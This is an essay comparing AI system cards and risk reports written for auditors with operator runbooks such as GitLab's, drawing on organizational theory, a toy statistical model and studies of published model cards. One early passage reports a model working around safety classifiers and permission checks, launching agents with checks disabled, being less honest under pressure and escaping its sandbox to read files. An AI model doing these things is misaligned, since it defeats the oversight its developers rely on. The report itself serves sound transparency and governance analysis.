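# Documentation written for auditors versus documentation written for operators

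## The two kinds of document and how a document can predict safety

Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems write about them for two quite different readers. An *auditor document* is one that a developer writes mainly so that someone outside the team can judge the system or the developer. That reader might be a regulator, an independent evaluator, or a customer deciding whether to buy. An *operator document* is for the people who run, deploy or repair a system, and they use it while they do so. (An operator here is anyone who does that work. Some AI companies use the word only for their business customers.)

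Both kinds of document contain information about safety, and it is not obvious which contains more. Outsiders who want to predict how safely a system will behave usually see only the auditor documents. If the operator documents are the better guide, outsiders are missing the more useful evidence. No known study has compared both kinds of document from the same developers with what later went wrong, so the evidence is indirect and comes from several fields.

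### Cards and risk reports

A *system card* is a long report on a deployed AI system, covering safety tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while vetted users get Mythos, which has looser limits in areas such as biology. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on November 11, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) six days later.

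Anthropic, the developer, wrote the card and ran most of the evaluations behind it, bringing in outside evaluators for some. That gives readers reason to be suspicious, but the card is less flattering than they might expect. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models. While monitoring internal use, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for tests, to read files outside it. Anthropic published that incident even though it rated it as low severity.

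Regulators are among the intended readers. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But there are many other readers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that investors, governments, campaigners and AI researchers make different decisions and need different information for them, so a single report won't serve them all. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, whose disclosure recommendations the article promotes, and Allison-Hope consults for it.) Anthropic's card has a four-page summary for readers with little time and about 200 pages of results for everyone else.

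A new card appears with each model release. Anthropic's cards are separate from its *risk report*, a developer's written assessment of the dangers its models pose and whether its safeguards suffice. A risk report covers all the company's models at once and comes out on its own schedule, and the card for a new model records how that model changes the latest report. In the 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low", up from an earlier "very low", and refers to the August 2026 risk report for the reason, which is recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI sometimes extends an old card instead of writing a new one, as in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later model GPT-6.1 Terra.

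When a card is wrong, the developer edits it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on April 7. A day later the company removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one, and it corrected its summary of an outside group's findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections after two days, including to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. These errors were small, and the company listed them openly. They did not affect the service, but an outside reader may already have formed a judgment from the faulty text.

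In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. They published the proposal in 2019 as *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They intended a card to run a page or two, with results broken down by conditions such as the demographic group of the people in the data. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, credit Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so a card about the model alone misses much of it. By their count, Meta has published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram features, written for ordinary users. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for much longer, more technical documents. Risk reports then widened the scope from one release to a whole company.

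Another document written for auditors is the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer has to explain how the test results support that conclusion, whereas the writer of a card can list the results and leave the reader to weigh them.

### Runbooks

A *runbook* is a set of step-by-step instructions for a known operating task or failure. Some teams call it a playbook, and Microsoft calls it a troubleshooting guide. Most companies keep theirs private. GitLab, which sells a platform for storing, testing and releasing software, publishes many of its runbooks, including those for its AI features. These features are built on models from other companies, including Anthropic, and GitLab's AI Gateway service passes each request to one of those models.

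GitLab wants its runbooks as short as possible yet "complete enough to be executed without further research". It suggests that troubleshooting instructions list the symptom, then the cause, then the solution. The reader is typically the engineer on call, who has just received an automatic alert and may never have seen this failure.

GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook, for example, covers what to do when one model provider goes down and GitLab has to move its traffic to another. The choice of model is part of the software image that GitLab deploys, so changing it normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. The runbook has a shortcut that takes about 2 to 5 minutes. The engineer first changes one setting in the company's store of secret values, naming only the features to move. Next, the engineer finds the most recent deployment and reruns its final job so that the service picks up the new setting. This step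 includes a warning that rerunning an older deployment by mistake would bring back an older version of the software and could undo security fixes. After the provider recovers, the engineer removes the override.

Another runbook, which GitLab addresses to product and support engineers, covers the feature that completes code as a programmer types. It contains two facts that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. The first is that a switch whose name suggests it moves completion traffic to a backup provider does not change the model at all. The second is that the backup is too small to carry all the traffic at peak. One of the two usual providers accepts at most 2.2 million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per minute in each region, while peak demand in Europe is about 5.4 million. It can therefore carry around 40% of that peak, and an engineer who sends it everything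 at a busy hour will cause new errors. This is quite a precise prediction of how the system will behave under stress.

People close to the work maintain runbooks. GitLab's *On-Call Processes and Policies* gives this job to the leader of each on-call rotation. Runbooks change in response to events, such as system changes and incidents, rather than on a release calendar. In GitLab's *update the failover solution document*, an engineer changed a runbook because the team had changed the mechanism it covered. GitLab's *Incident Management* handbook page describes a loop in which the lessons of each incident go back into documentation and training. In a proposal for a shared troubleshooting guide to its chat assistant, GitLab staff gave the example of someone adding a missing log search to the runbook after it proves critical in finding a cause.

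A wrong or missing runbook slows the operator down in the middle of an incident. In November 2024 GitLab's chat assistant failed on staging, the company's test environment, and two staff members searched the runbook for the steps to switch provider, but it didn't include them. They still switched quickly, thanks to what GitLab's *[Corrective Action] Document provider failover strategy for Anthropic-on-Vertex to Anthropic* calls "a little bit of tribal knowledge". The same ticket includes a request to document the procedure. When the runbook is not enough, GitLab requires the on-call engineer to escalate to an incident manager and a communications manager.

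The two kinds of document overlap somewhat. GitLab's *Runbook for audit evidence gathering procedures* is written for operators but produces evidence for auditors. It has engineers collect lists of who can access production systems, time-stamp the commands and sign the files cryptographically. GitLab's *Controlled Document Procedure* requires policies and similar documents to carry a label showing whether they are audit-facing. These documents must also be reviewed at least once a year, and only designated people can approve changes to them. All other documents can change freely.

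A bigger difficulty is that the two examples are hard to compare, because Anthropic trains models while GitLab pays to use other companies' models. The GitLab runbooks on AI described here deal with outages, so an engineer could follow all of them perfectly while the model gave dangerous advice. A frontier developer's runbooks for misuse or for a misbehaving agent would make a fairer comparison, but developers generally don't publish those.

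### The same split in law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to prepare technical documentation that authorities can use to check compliance. This includes how the provider designed and tested the system and how it manages the risks. Article 13 requires instructions for *deployers*, the organizations that use the system. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, the human oversight it needs and its maintenance. For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, Annex XI lists what the developer must have ready for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must give to companies that build the model into their own products.

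Instructions for use count as an operator document, though they are very different from a runbook. The provider writes them for strangers at another company and cannot know which engineer is on call there.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with a transition period until August 2027 for models already on the market. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products, and the 2026 amendments resulted from that proposal. Providers of high-risk systems therefore have to take their deadlines from the amended text, not the 2024 one.

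California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a transparency report. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, starting January 1, 2027.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether documents "predict" safety can mean at least three things, and a study of one seldom settles another.

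*Comparative prediction* means using the quality of documents to predict which organizations or products will later suffer less harm. An insurer could use such a link even if the documents did nothing to prevent harm, because careful developers may also write careful documents. But incidents can also lead to more documentation. GitLab's staff add to runbooks after things go wrong, so a long runbook may belong to a well-run service or to one that breaks every month. To distinguish these cases, anyone comparing page and incident counts across companies needs data on the order in which the pages were written and the incidents occurred.

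*Claim accuracy*, a narrower concept, is whether a specific statement in a document matches what someone later measures. GitLab staff can check the 2-to-5-minute figure at the next provider outage. Other claims are harder to check. Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a way of getting a model past its safeguards. If somebody finds one next month, the statement will still have been true when Anthropic wrote it. Accuracy also doesn't cover omissions, so a developer can get every number in a document right and still leave out the failure that matters.

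*Causal effect* is whether having the document changes what people or systems do. A clean test is to give some responders the runbook and others nothing, then compare their *time to mitigate*, the time from the start of an incident until its effects stop. GitLab's November 2024 incident is a single case with no comparison, but the two staff members coped without the written steps because they already knew the process. This suggests that a runbook probably matters most when nobody who knows the process is available. Auditor documents act less directly, since they have an effect only if a regulator delays a release, a customer goes elsewhere, or the developer, knowing outsiders will look for the result, runs a test it would otherwise have skipped.

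A document can have one of the three properties and lack the others. Even a completely accurate card changes nothing if nobody acts on it. A runbook may halve the length of outages, but if every company has one, it can't be used to rank them.

### One failure in a thousand

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, finds one unsafe answer and publishes the result in a system card. The observed failure rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be much lower or higher because the estimate is based on a single failure.

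The standard way to compute that range exactly is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Call the true failure rate *p*. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which one or more failures would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0025%.

The upper end is the rate at which one failure or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.56%.

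If users send 10 million similar requests, the developer should expect between roughly 250 and 56,000 failures, a range whose ends differ by a factor of about 220. Even with no failures in 1,000 prompts, the upper end would still be about 0.37%, or 37,000 failures. To estimate a rate near 0.1% to within a fifth either way, the developer would need about 100,000 prompts.

All this assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts. They often don't, and no interval corrects for the difference. Rates from actual use, like Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, avoid part of the problem, but they include only what the monitor detected.

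The card gives a rate and perhaps a list of safeguards. The runbook covers what to do when the rate goes up. GitLab's template for alert playbooks has fields for the alert's threshold and the reasoning behind it, how to judge severity, how to roll back a recent change, and when and to whom to escalate. One finished playbook, GitLab's *AiGatewayServiceRunwayIngressTrafficCessationRegional*, covers an AI Gateway alert that fires when a US region that had traffic an hour ago has had none for 30 minutes. The engineer first checks for a false alarm, then looks for a recent change and considers rolling it back. The playbook lists separate contacts for Google Cloud faults, Anthropic faults and help from GitLab's own team. It is less complete than the template and gives no reason for choosing 30 minutes.

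Rolling back is what Google's *Incident Response* calls a generic mitigation, a blunt step that responders can take before they understand the cause. In one outage, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes, and Google's engineers listed the lack of a generic mitigation among the failings.

The value of such details can be estimated. If the 10 million requests arrive evenly over one day, about 6,900 a minute, and a bad update pushes the failure rate to 0.5%, about 35 requests a minute fail. This example uses GitLab's timings and assumes that the alert takes 30 minutes to fire and the engineer acts at once. The episode then ends after about 1,100 to 1,200 failures with the 2-to-5-minute procedure, or 2,100 to 3,100 with the ordinary 30-to-60-minute deployment. The model and its card are the same in both cases. A rate of 0.5% also lies inside the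 card's original interval, so an outsider with only the card could not tell that anything had changed.

However, the calculation works only if something counts the failures. GitLab's alert fires when a region has no requests at all, so a gateway that passed along dangerous answers at full speed would never trigger it. The test result in the card, despite its wide interval, may be the only number anyone has for that kind of failure.

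## Theory: how the expected reader changes what gets written

People who write a system card know that regulators and critics will read it, while people who write a runbook expect a colleague to follow it during an outage. Since the 1970s, sociologists and safety researchers have developed theories about how such expectations affect a document. Most give reasons to distrust what organizations write for outsiders. The theories grew out of work on schools, hospitals, oil companies and industrial workplaces, so applying them to AI developers takes some guesswork.

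### Decoupling and auditability

*Decoupling* is a gap between an organization's formal paperwork and its daily work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) traced it to a conflict between looking legitimate to outsiders and getting the work done. An organization's funding and survival depend on its legitimacy, so it adopts the policies and procedures that people expect of a responsible organization, whether or not they help with the work. But these general procedures may not fit the specific work, as when a mandated curriculum doesn't suit the students in the room. Enforcing the procedures strictly would then damage the work, and inspecting the work closely would expose the mismatch. So the organization keeps the procedures on paper, lets its staff sort out the work informally and avoids looking hard at the results. Meyer and Rowan gave the example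 of hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing a lot in practice. If AI developers behave this way, their cards will settle on a common format and a common set of assurances, and readers won't be able to use them to tell careful companies from careless ones. This could happen even if the cards contain no false statements. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence such organizations project is "in no way fraudulent", since staff who believe in the procedures often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running.

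Decoupling should be rarer where outsiders can easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan listed research and development units, along with schools and government bureaucracies, among the organizations whose output is hard to judge. An AI company produces both kinds of output. Customers notice within minutes that a service is down, but neither they nor the company can easily tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon. On this reasoning, a company's writing about catastrophic risk is more likely to be decoupled than its writing about reliability.

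Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions with examples but did not test them. Their prediction that organizations would hide data on their own performance fits the AI case poorly, since Anthropic's cards contain a lot of such data, including the incident in which a model read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic still decides which tests to run, so some decoupling could persist despite the disclosure.

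Under decoupling, an organization produces the paperwork but works much as before. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Power (1999) was more worried about audits that do change the work. Organizations that expect an audit create records and control systems for the auditor to inspect, and gradually focus on whatever leaves a record. An AI developer might put its effort into safety tests that produce a score and neglect an experienced engineer's unease about a model, which no auditor can check. Its card could then be accurate but still a poor guide to the model's safety.

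It is unclear how often auditing distorts work. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses the criticism that *The Audit Society* sampled on the dependent variable, meaning that it chose cases where the effect it set out to explain was already present. Such cases can show that auditing sometimes distorts work, but not how commonly.

### Plans that reassure and work that demonstrates

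In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills. He called many of them *fantasy documents* because they reassured the public but had no chance of working. The idea came to him in Alaska after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

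The oil industry's planners expected that if 4,000 barrels spilled in Alaska, skimming boats would collect 1,000 barrels and shore crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached land, for a total of more than 60% of the oil. Clarke counts 20% as a success and wrote in 2010 that no response on open water had ever achieved it. He says the planners took their assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a cleanup can work, and applied them to big spills with little change. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes electric utilities similarly basing their plans for nuclear accidents on their experience with natural disasters.

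Competent people can make this mistake in good faith. An AI developer would make it by testing a model in short conversations and then assuring regulators that the model was safe to run unsupervised for days. Readers share some of the blame. Guillén notes that in Clarke's account these plans emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and the press. If a regulator won't approve an activity without a plan for the worst case, somebody will write one, even if nobody knows how to handle that case.

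The spill plans were auditor documents, since their main purpose was to persuade outsiders. They looked like operator documents because they told responders what to do. The same could be true of an AI company's "incident response plan", and readers couldn't tell from the title. A better test is whether the people on call ever open the plan or practice with it.

Guillén mainly complains that Clarke never decides whether fantasy documents are useless or harmful. A reader learns nothing about safety from a useless plan. If plans do harm by making staff less vigilant, an impressive one might even be a bad sign. Guillén suspects that they do harm. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) suggest how in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*. They call a document an *enabling device* when it allows work to start, for instance by meeting a requirement in a contract. Once the document exists, people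 may believe that somebody has dealt with the risk, and they begin to manage the document instead of the hazard. A system card could play this role at an AI company that won't release a model without one. The argument is purely theoretical, but accident inquiries contain apparent cases. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), for example, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft declared the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not".

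*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) makes a broader distinction. *Safety work* is everything an organization does mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training sessions. The *safety of work* is the actual prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, organizations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan see safety work as primarily a performance, which may or may not also prevent injuries.

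Provan and Rae (2020) explained the idea to Australian workplace inspectors in a talk, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* Rae said that a worker might pause to check for hazards because it helps, but writes the check down so that someone can see it later. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) reported in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* that safety staff concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on showing that the organization valued it. The staff found it hard to get physical changes made, and often couldn't say what a given task was meant to achieve.

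Inspectors ask for paperwork partly because they can't watch the work. Rae described road crews so mobile that even their own company had to phone the supervisor to find them. AI regulators have a similar problem, because most of a model's behavior happens in private conversations and inside customers' software.

Rae told the inspectors that some safety work certainly keeps people safer, but that there is very little specific evidence about which parts do. A lack of evidence is a weak reason to dismiss system cards, and it would count equally against runbooks that nobody has evaluated.

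### Work as imagined and work as done

Runbooks have a related weakness, because anyone who writes a procedure has to imagine the conditions in which others will follow it. *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) contrasts *work as imagined*, the assumptions people make about how someone should do a job, with *work as done*, what actually happens. GitLab's shortcut for switching model providers takes 2 to 5 minutes if the company's store of secret values and its deployment system are both working, but in a bad enough outage they might not be.

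The size of the gap depends partly on whether people are planning their own work or someone else's. People planning their own day soon notice when things turn out differently, and they adjust. People writing procedures for others, in another place and at another time, get little of that feedback. A runbook maintained by the on-call lead is close to the first situation. The instructions for use that the EU's AI Act requires are much closer to the second, so they are likely to be less accurate about daily practice.

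Shorrock, in *Work-as-imagined and work-as-done*, adds two more categories, *work as prescribed* and *work as disclosed*. A runbook is work as prescribed, and a developer's description of its testing and monitoring in a system card is work as disclosed, which people tend to adjust to suit the listener. Neither document directly records what staff do.

Hollnagel doesn't think organizations should try to eliminate the gap between written procedures and actual work, because conditions keep changing and staff often keep a system safe by departing from the procedure. An outsider who finds that engineers ignored a runbook therefore needs to know why before drawing any conclusion about safety.

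Procedures also go out of date. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor writing in the air traffic safety magazine HindSight (2017), reported that 28% of the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines at his organization were out of date. People had opened nearly 19% of them fewer than five times in total, including times the authors opened them. Horsley attributed this to staff often writing such documents to satisfy external agencies. The figures are therefore evidence that documents go stale and that outside pressure can turn a supposed operator document into an auditor document. They come from one organization, and no comparable figures are available for AI runbooks. GitLab's runbooks may well be more current, since engineers use them and correct them after incidents.

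Even a perfectly maintained runbook has two other weaknesses. Staff write runbooks about failures they have seen or can easily picture, so the rarest and worst events are the most likely to be missing. A runbook also takes the system's design for granted, so it is not the place to question whether the model is safe enough to offer at all. A good safety case has to address both that question and rare disasters.

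### What a skeptical reader can add

There is a serious argument that writing for auditors makes a document more informative, because an author who expects hard questions has to find evidence. A developer might feel that its model is honest, but to convince a doubtful outsider it has to define honesty, build a test and report the result. Some of those results will surprise the developer too.

Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing is not inherently harmful, because formal accounts can make a value visible inside an organization and give people a way to act on it. He cites the cost of patient care, which was only an idea among health economists until accountants began to measure it. Measuring how often a model gives deceptive answers could do the same for honesty in an AI company, where engineers might otherwise have nothing to weigh against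 the numbers for speed and revenue.

Psychologists have found mixed evidence that having to justify oneself improves judgment. A chapter on accountability in US intelligence agencies, in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), warns that it is "no panacea" and says it can change how analysts think or only what they say they think. A researcher quoted in The Atlantic is more pessimistic, reporting that only specialized, carefully designed forms of accountability make people more self-critical and that most forms bring no benefit.

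Authors who know which answer their readers want find it easiest to supply that answer. They are more inclined to look for the flaws a critic would find when they don't know what readers want and haven't yet committed themselves. System cards partly meet these conditions. Their readers range from investors to campaigners, so no single answer will please everyone. But a card accompanies a release, and the company may have all but decided to go ahead by the time staff write the card's conclusions. An outside review would probably do more good if it started before then.

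Publication also puts pressure on developers to report accurately and fully. Anyone with access to a model can test some of the claims in its card, and Anthropic has corrected cards within days. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If one developer publishes its results on sandbox escapes and a rival publishes nothing, readers may assume that the rival's results are worse, which gives a rival with decent results a reason to publish. This works only if readers notice the omission and can tell a demanding test from an easy one. A private runbook doesn't face this scrutiny, but engineers test it whenever they follow it in an incident.

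Punishment can make people less candid. Provan told the inspectors about field staff at one company who said, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." If journalists and regulators treat every admission in a system card as a scandal, developers have a reason to look less hard for problems. Readers who want informative cards have to judge false or missing claims more harshly than bad news.

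### A small model

A simple model can show how these arguments trade off. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the quality of a company's auditor document, *D*, is the sum of three things:

*D* = *S* + *P* + *e*

Suppose document quality is *D* = *S* + *P* + *e*, where *S* is how safe the company's system really is, *P* is the effort it puts into impressing readers, and *e* is random noise. Suppose also that the three are independent, with standard deviations across companies of 1, 1 and 0.5. The variance of *D* is then 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The covariance of *D* with *S* is 1, so the correlation between document quality and true safety is 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

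Now suppose that less safe companies polish more, perhaps because they have more to explain away, giving *S* and *P* a correlation of −0.5. The covariance of *D* with *S* drops to 0.5 and the variance of *D* to 1.25, so the correlation between *D* and *S* falls to 0.5 / √1.25 ≈ 0.45.

An operator document has no *P*, since nobody is trying to impress the engineer on call. But it may be stale or incomplete, so let its noise have a standard deviation of 1. The document's correlation with safety is then 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71.

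These correlations are easier to interpret as the probability of guessing correctly which of two randomly chosen companies is safer, if the guess is always the one with the better document. If all the terms are normally distributed, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. The table gives the results for these three cases and for four variations.

| Document and assumption | Correlation with safety | Chance of picking the safer company |
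|---|---|---|
| Auditor: polish unrelated to safety | 0.67 | 73% |
| Auditor: less safe companies polish more | 0.45 | 65% |
| Auditor: safer companies polish more (correlation of 0.5) | 0.83 | 81% |
| Operator: noise of 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Operator: noise of 1.5 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Operator: noise of 1, and half the variation in safety comes from rare disasters that the document omits | 0.41 | 63% |
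| Both documents, weighted as well as possible (polish unrelated to safety, operator noise of 1) | 0.80 | 80% |

In the basic comparison, the operator document wins narrowly, by 75% to 73%. It would lose if the standard deviation of polish were below about 0.87 instead of 1, or if the operator document's noise were above about 1.12. The case in the third row is also quite plausible, since careful companies may write careful documents. Polish is then evidence of safety, and the auditor document wins comfortably.

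Among other simplifications, the model treats safety as a single number, although a company can be excellent at handling outages and poor at preventing misuse. True safety also counts in full toward the quality of an auditor document. If decoupling were complete, *S* would drop out of the equation, and with polish unrelated to safety, the correlation would be zero.

Which kind of document is better depends on how much developers polish what they write for auditors, whether less safe developers polish more, and how stale or incomplete their runbooks are. Theory can't answer these questions, so the answers have to come from evidence about real documents.

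## Content analyses of published model cards and system cards

Published cards are easier to study than runbooks, most of which are private. Researchers usually do a *content analysis*, in which they collect a set of cards, decide what a good card should include, and count how many include it. The counts show what developers choose to tell outsiders, and that many model cards contain a fair amount of help for operators.

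### Hugging Face in 2022

The largest counts come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022, or about 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

A search for keywords that mark each section found that about 74% of the model cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47% covered evaluation and 39% covered limitations. These cards averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards.

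Only 2% of cards covered environmental impact, and about 85% of those sections seem to have come straight from the templates of automatic model-building tools, so the developers may never have considered the subject.

Disclaimers are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues found them in 11.6% of limitations sections overall but in 89.2% of those in the top 100. The gap was much smaller for discussion of flaws in the data, which appeared in 30.1% overall and 51.4% in the top 100. Developers with many readers may add disclaimers to protect themselves, as the theories about writing for outsiders would suggest. But a popular medical model also has more users who might mistake it for a diagnostic tool, and it is sensible to warn them.

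Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) had studied the same site three months earlier, in July 2022, for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*. Of 55,280 models, 21,902 (39.62%) had cards with some content. Two of the researchers then matched each section of 378 randomly chosen cards by hand to the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats and recommendations. About 31% had an empty section on intended use. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues note that Bhat and colleagues, who read 50 cards, had also found ethics to be the least documented topic.

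The two studies report very different figures for how often developers admit a model's weaknesses, 17% in one and 0.3% in the other. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. The 2019 template has no section called "limitations", and some Hugging Face cards put limitations and intended uses under a joint heading. A keyword search would find that text, but someone sorting sections by the template could easily file it under intended use. Any single figure for how many cards "cover risk" therefore depends heavily on who counted and how.

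Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking 40 minutes. The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It did the same for 92 similar models whose cards it did not change. Subtracting the change in this control group from the change in the first group removes any changes that affected all the models.

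With new cards, downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through the same holiday. A good card may well attract downloads, but only one of the two batches showed an effect, and it was the smaller one.

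### Counts from 2025

By April 2025 Hugging Face had more than 1.6 million models, so the 2022 figures are now mostly out of date. That month, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues selected 90 cards for *AI Model Cards* from the most downloaded, liked or trending models on four sites. They took 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, and 10 each from Nvidia's and Google's own catalogs. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

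| Cards | Training | Evaluation | Limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: all 32,111 cards, 2022 | 74% | 15% | 17% |
| Liang and colleagues: 100 most downloaded models, 2022 | 81% | 47% | 39% |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues: 378 sampled cards, 2022 | 58% | 42% | 0.3% |
| Mehraj and colleagues: 90 popular models, 2025 | 43% | 40% | 42% |

Because the 2025 sample consists of popular models, it is best to compare it with the 100 most downloaded models of 2022. Developers covered limitations about as often as before, and evaluation slightly less often. The fall in the training column may be an artifact, since the 2022 study counted any section on training and the 2025 study looked for information on the data. The sites and methods differ too much for small differences to be meaningful, but there is no sign of a large improvement over those two and a half years.

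Mehraj and colleagues found that 34 of the 90 cards named some risk but only four described a way to reduce it, which is probably the finding an operator would care about most. For bias, 22 cards named it and five described a way to reduce it. None of the cards claimed that the model complied with any regulation, although six from Nvidia described following some parts of Europe's data protection law.

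The same company can also document its models very differently. In the sample, the seven cards for Google's Gemini models had less information than the three for its Gemma models. This may be because Gemma's users are operators who download the model and run it themselves, so they need the details to do their work, while Gemini runs on Google's servers.

Much of what developers put in model cards is for operators. Mehraj and colleagues found that sections on intended use focused more on how to run the model than on what it was for. Liang and colleagues had found practical guidance, such as installation steps and example code, in 25% of the sections on use, and warnings about misuse in only 8%.

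The guidance in model cards helps people start using a model but doesn't help them respond when it fails. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines and several other sources, then checked ten model cards against them. Seven explained how to interact with the model. None described how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, how to challenge harmful behavior, or how the developer would report harm to the people affected. GitLab's runbooks, by contrast, include contacts and escalation steps for when something goes wrong.

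Five of those ten cards belonged to models that were trending in early 2025, and together they met only 11 of the 43 requirements. The other five came from a list of cards that earlier researchers had praised, and together they met 13. The low totals are partly due to the original 2019 template, which covers only 20 of the 43. The scoring was sometimes generous. Four of the five praised cards got credit for a risk assessment, though Puhlfürß and colleagues say that most of them discussed biases and performance limits without assessing the risks thoroughly. Because the sample was only ten cards and one researcher did most of the coding at each stage, the exact totals matter less than the almost complete lack of information about what happens after release.

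### Frontier system cards in 2026

The companies with the most capable models write far longer cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 recent model and system cards, totaling about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 60 times the average for Hugging Face's top 100 in 2022. At 240 words a minute, an average system card takes over two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 33.

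New model cards and system cards come out frequently. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 models from nine companies, lists ten models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April and September 2026, although some share a card. OpenAI's longest card in the index, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, and Anthropic's cards are longer than that on average.

Even someone who read all the cards would struggle to say which models are safer. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests, the model's behavior or the decision to release it. Some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others a handful. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may give the model different tools, choose different subsets of tasks, or let it reason for different lengths of time.

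Comparing a company's new model with its old one can be difficult. As models approach the top score on a benchmark, the benchmark stops distinguishing between them, so companies reasonably switch to harder tests. The two models' cards may then have few tests in common. Sometimes there is no earlier card worth comparing. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model to come with extensive documentation.

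Frontier developers have all adopted the system card but have not settled on its contents. This variety is slightly surprising, because Meyer and Rowan predicted that such companies would look alike on paper. Readers do not yet have a common measure for ranking companies by their cards, and differences between cards may reflect the choice of tests as much as the models.

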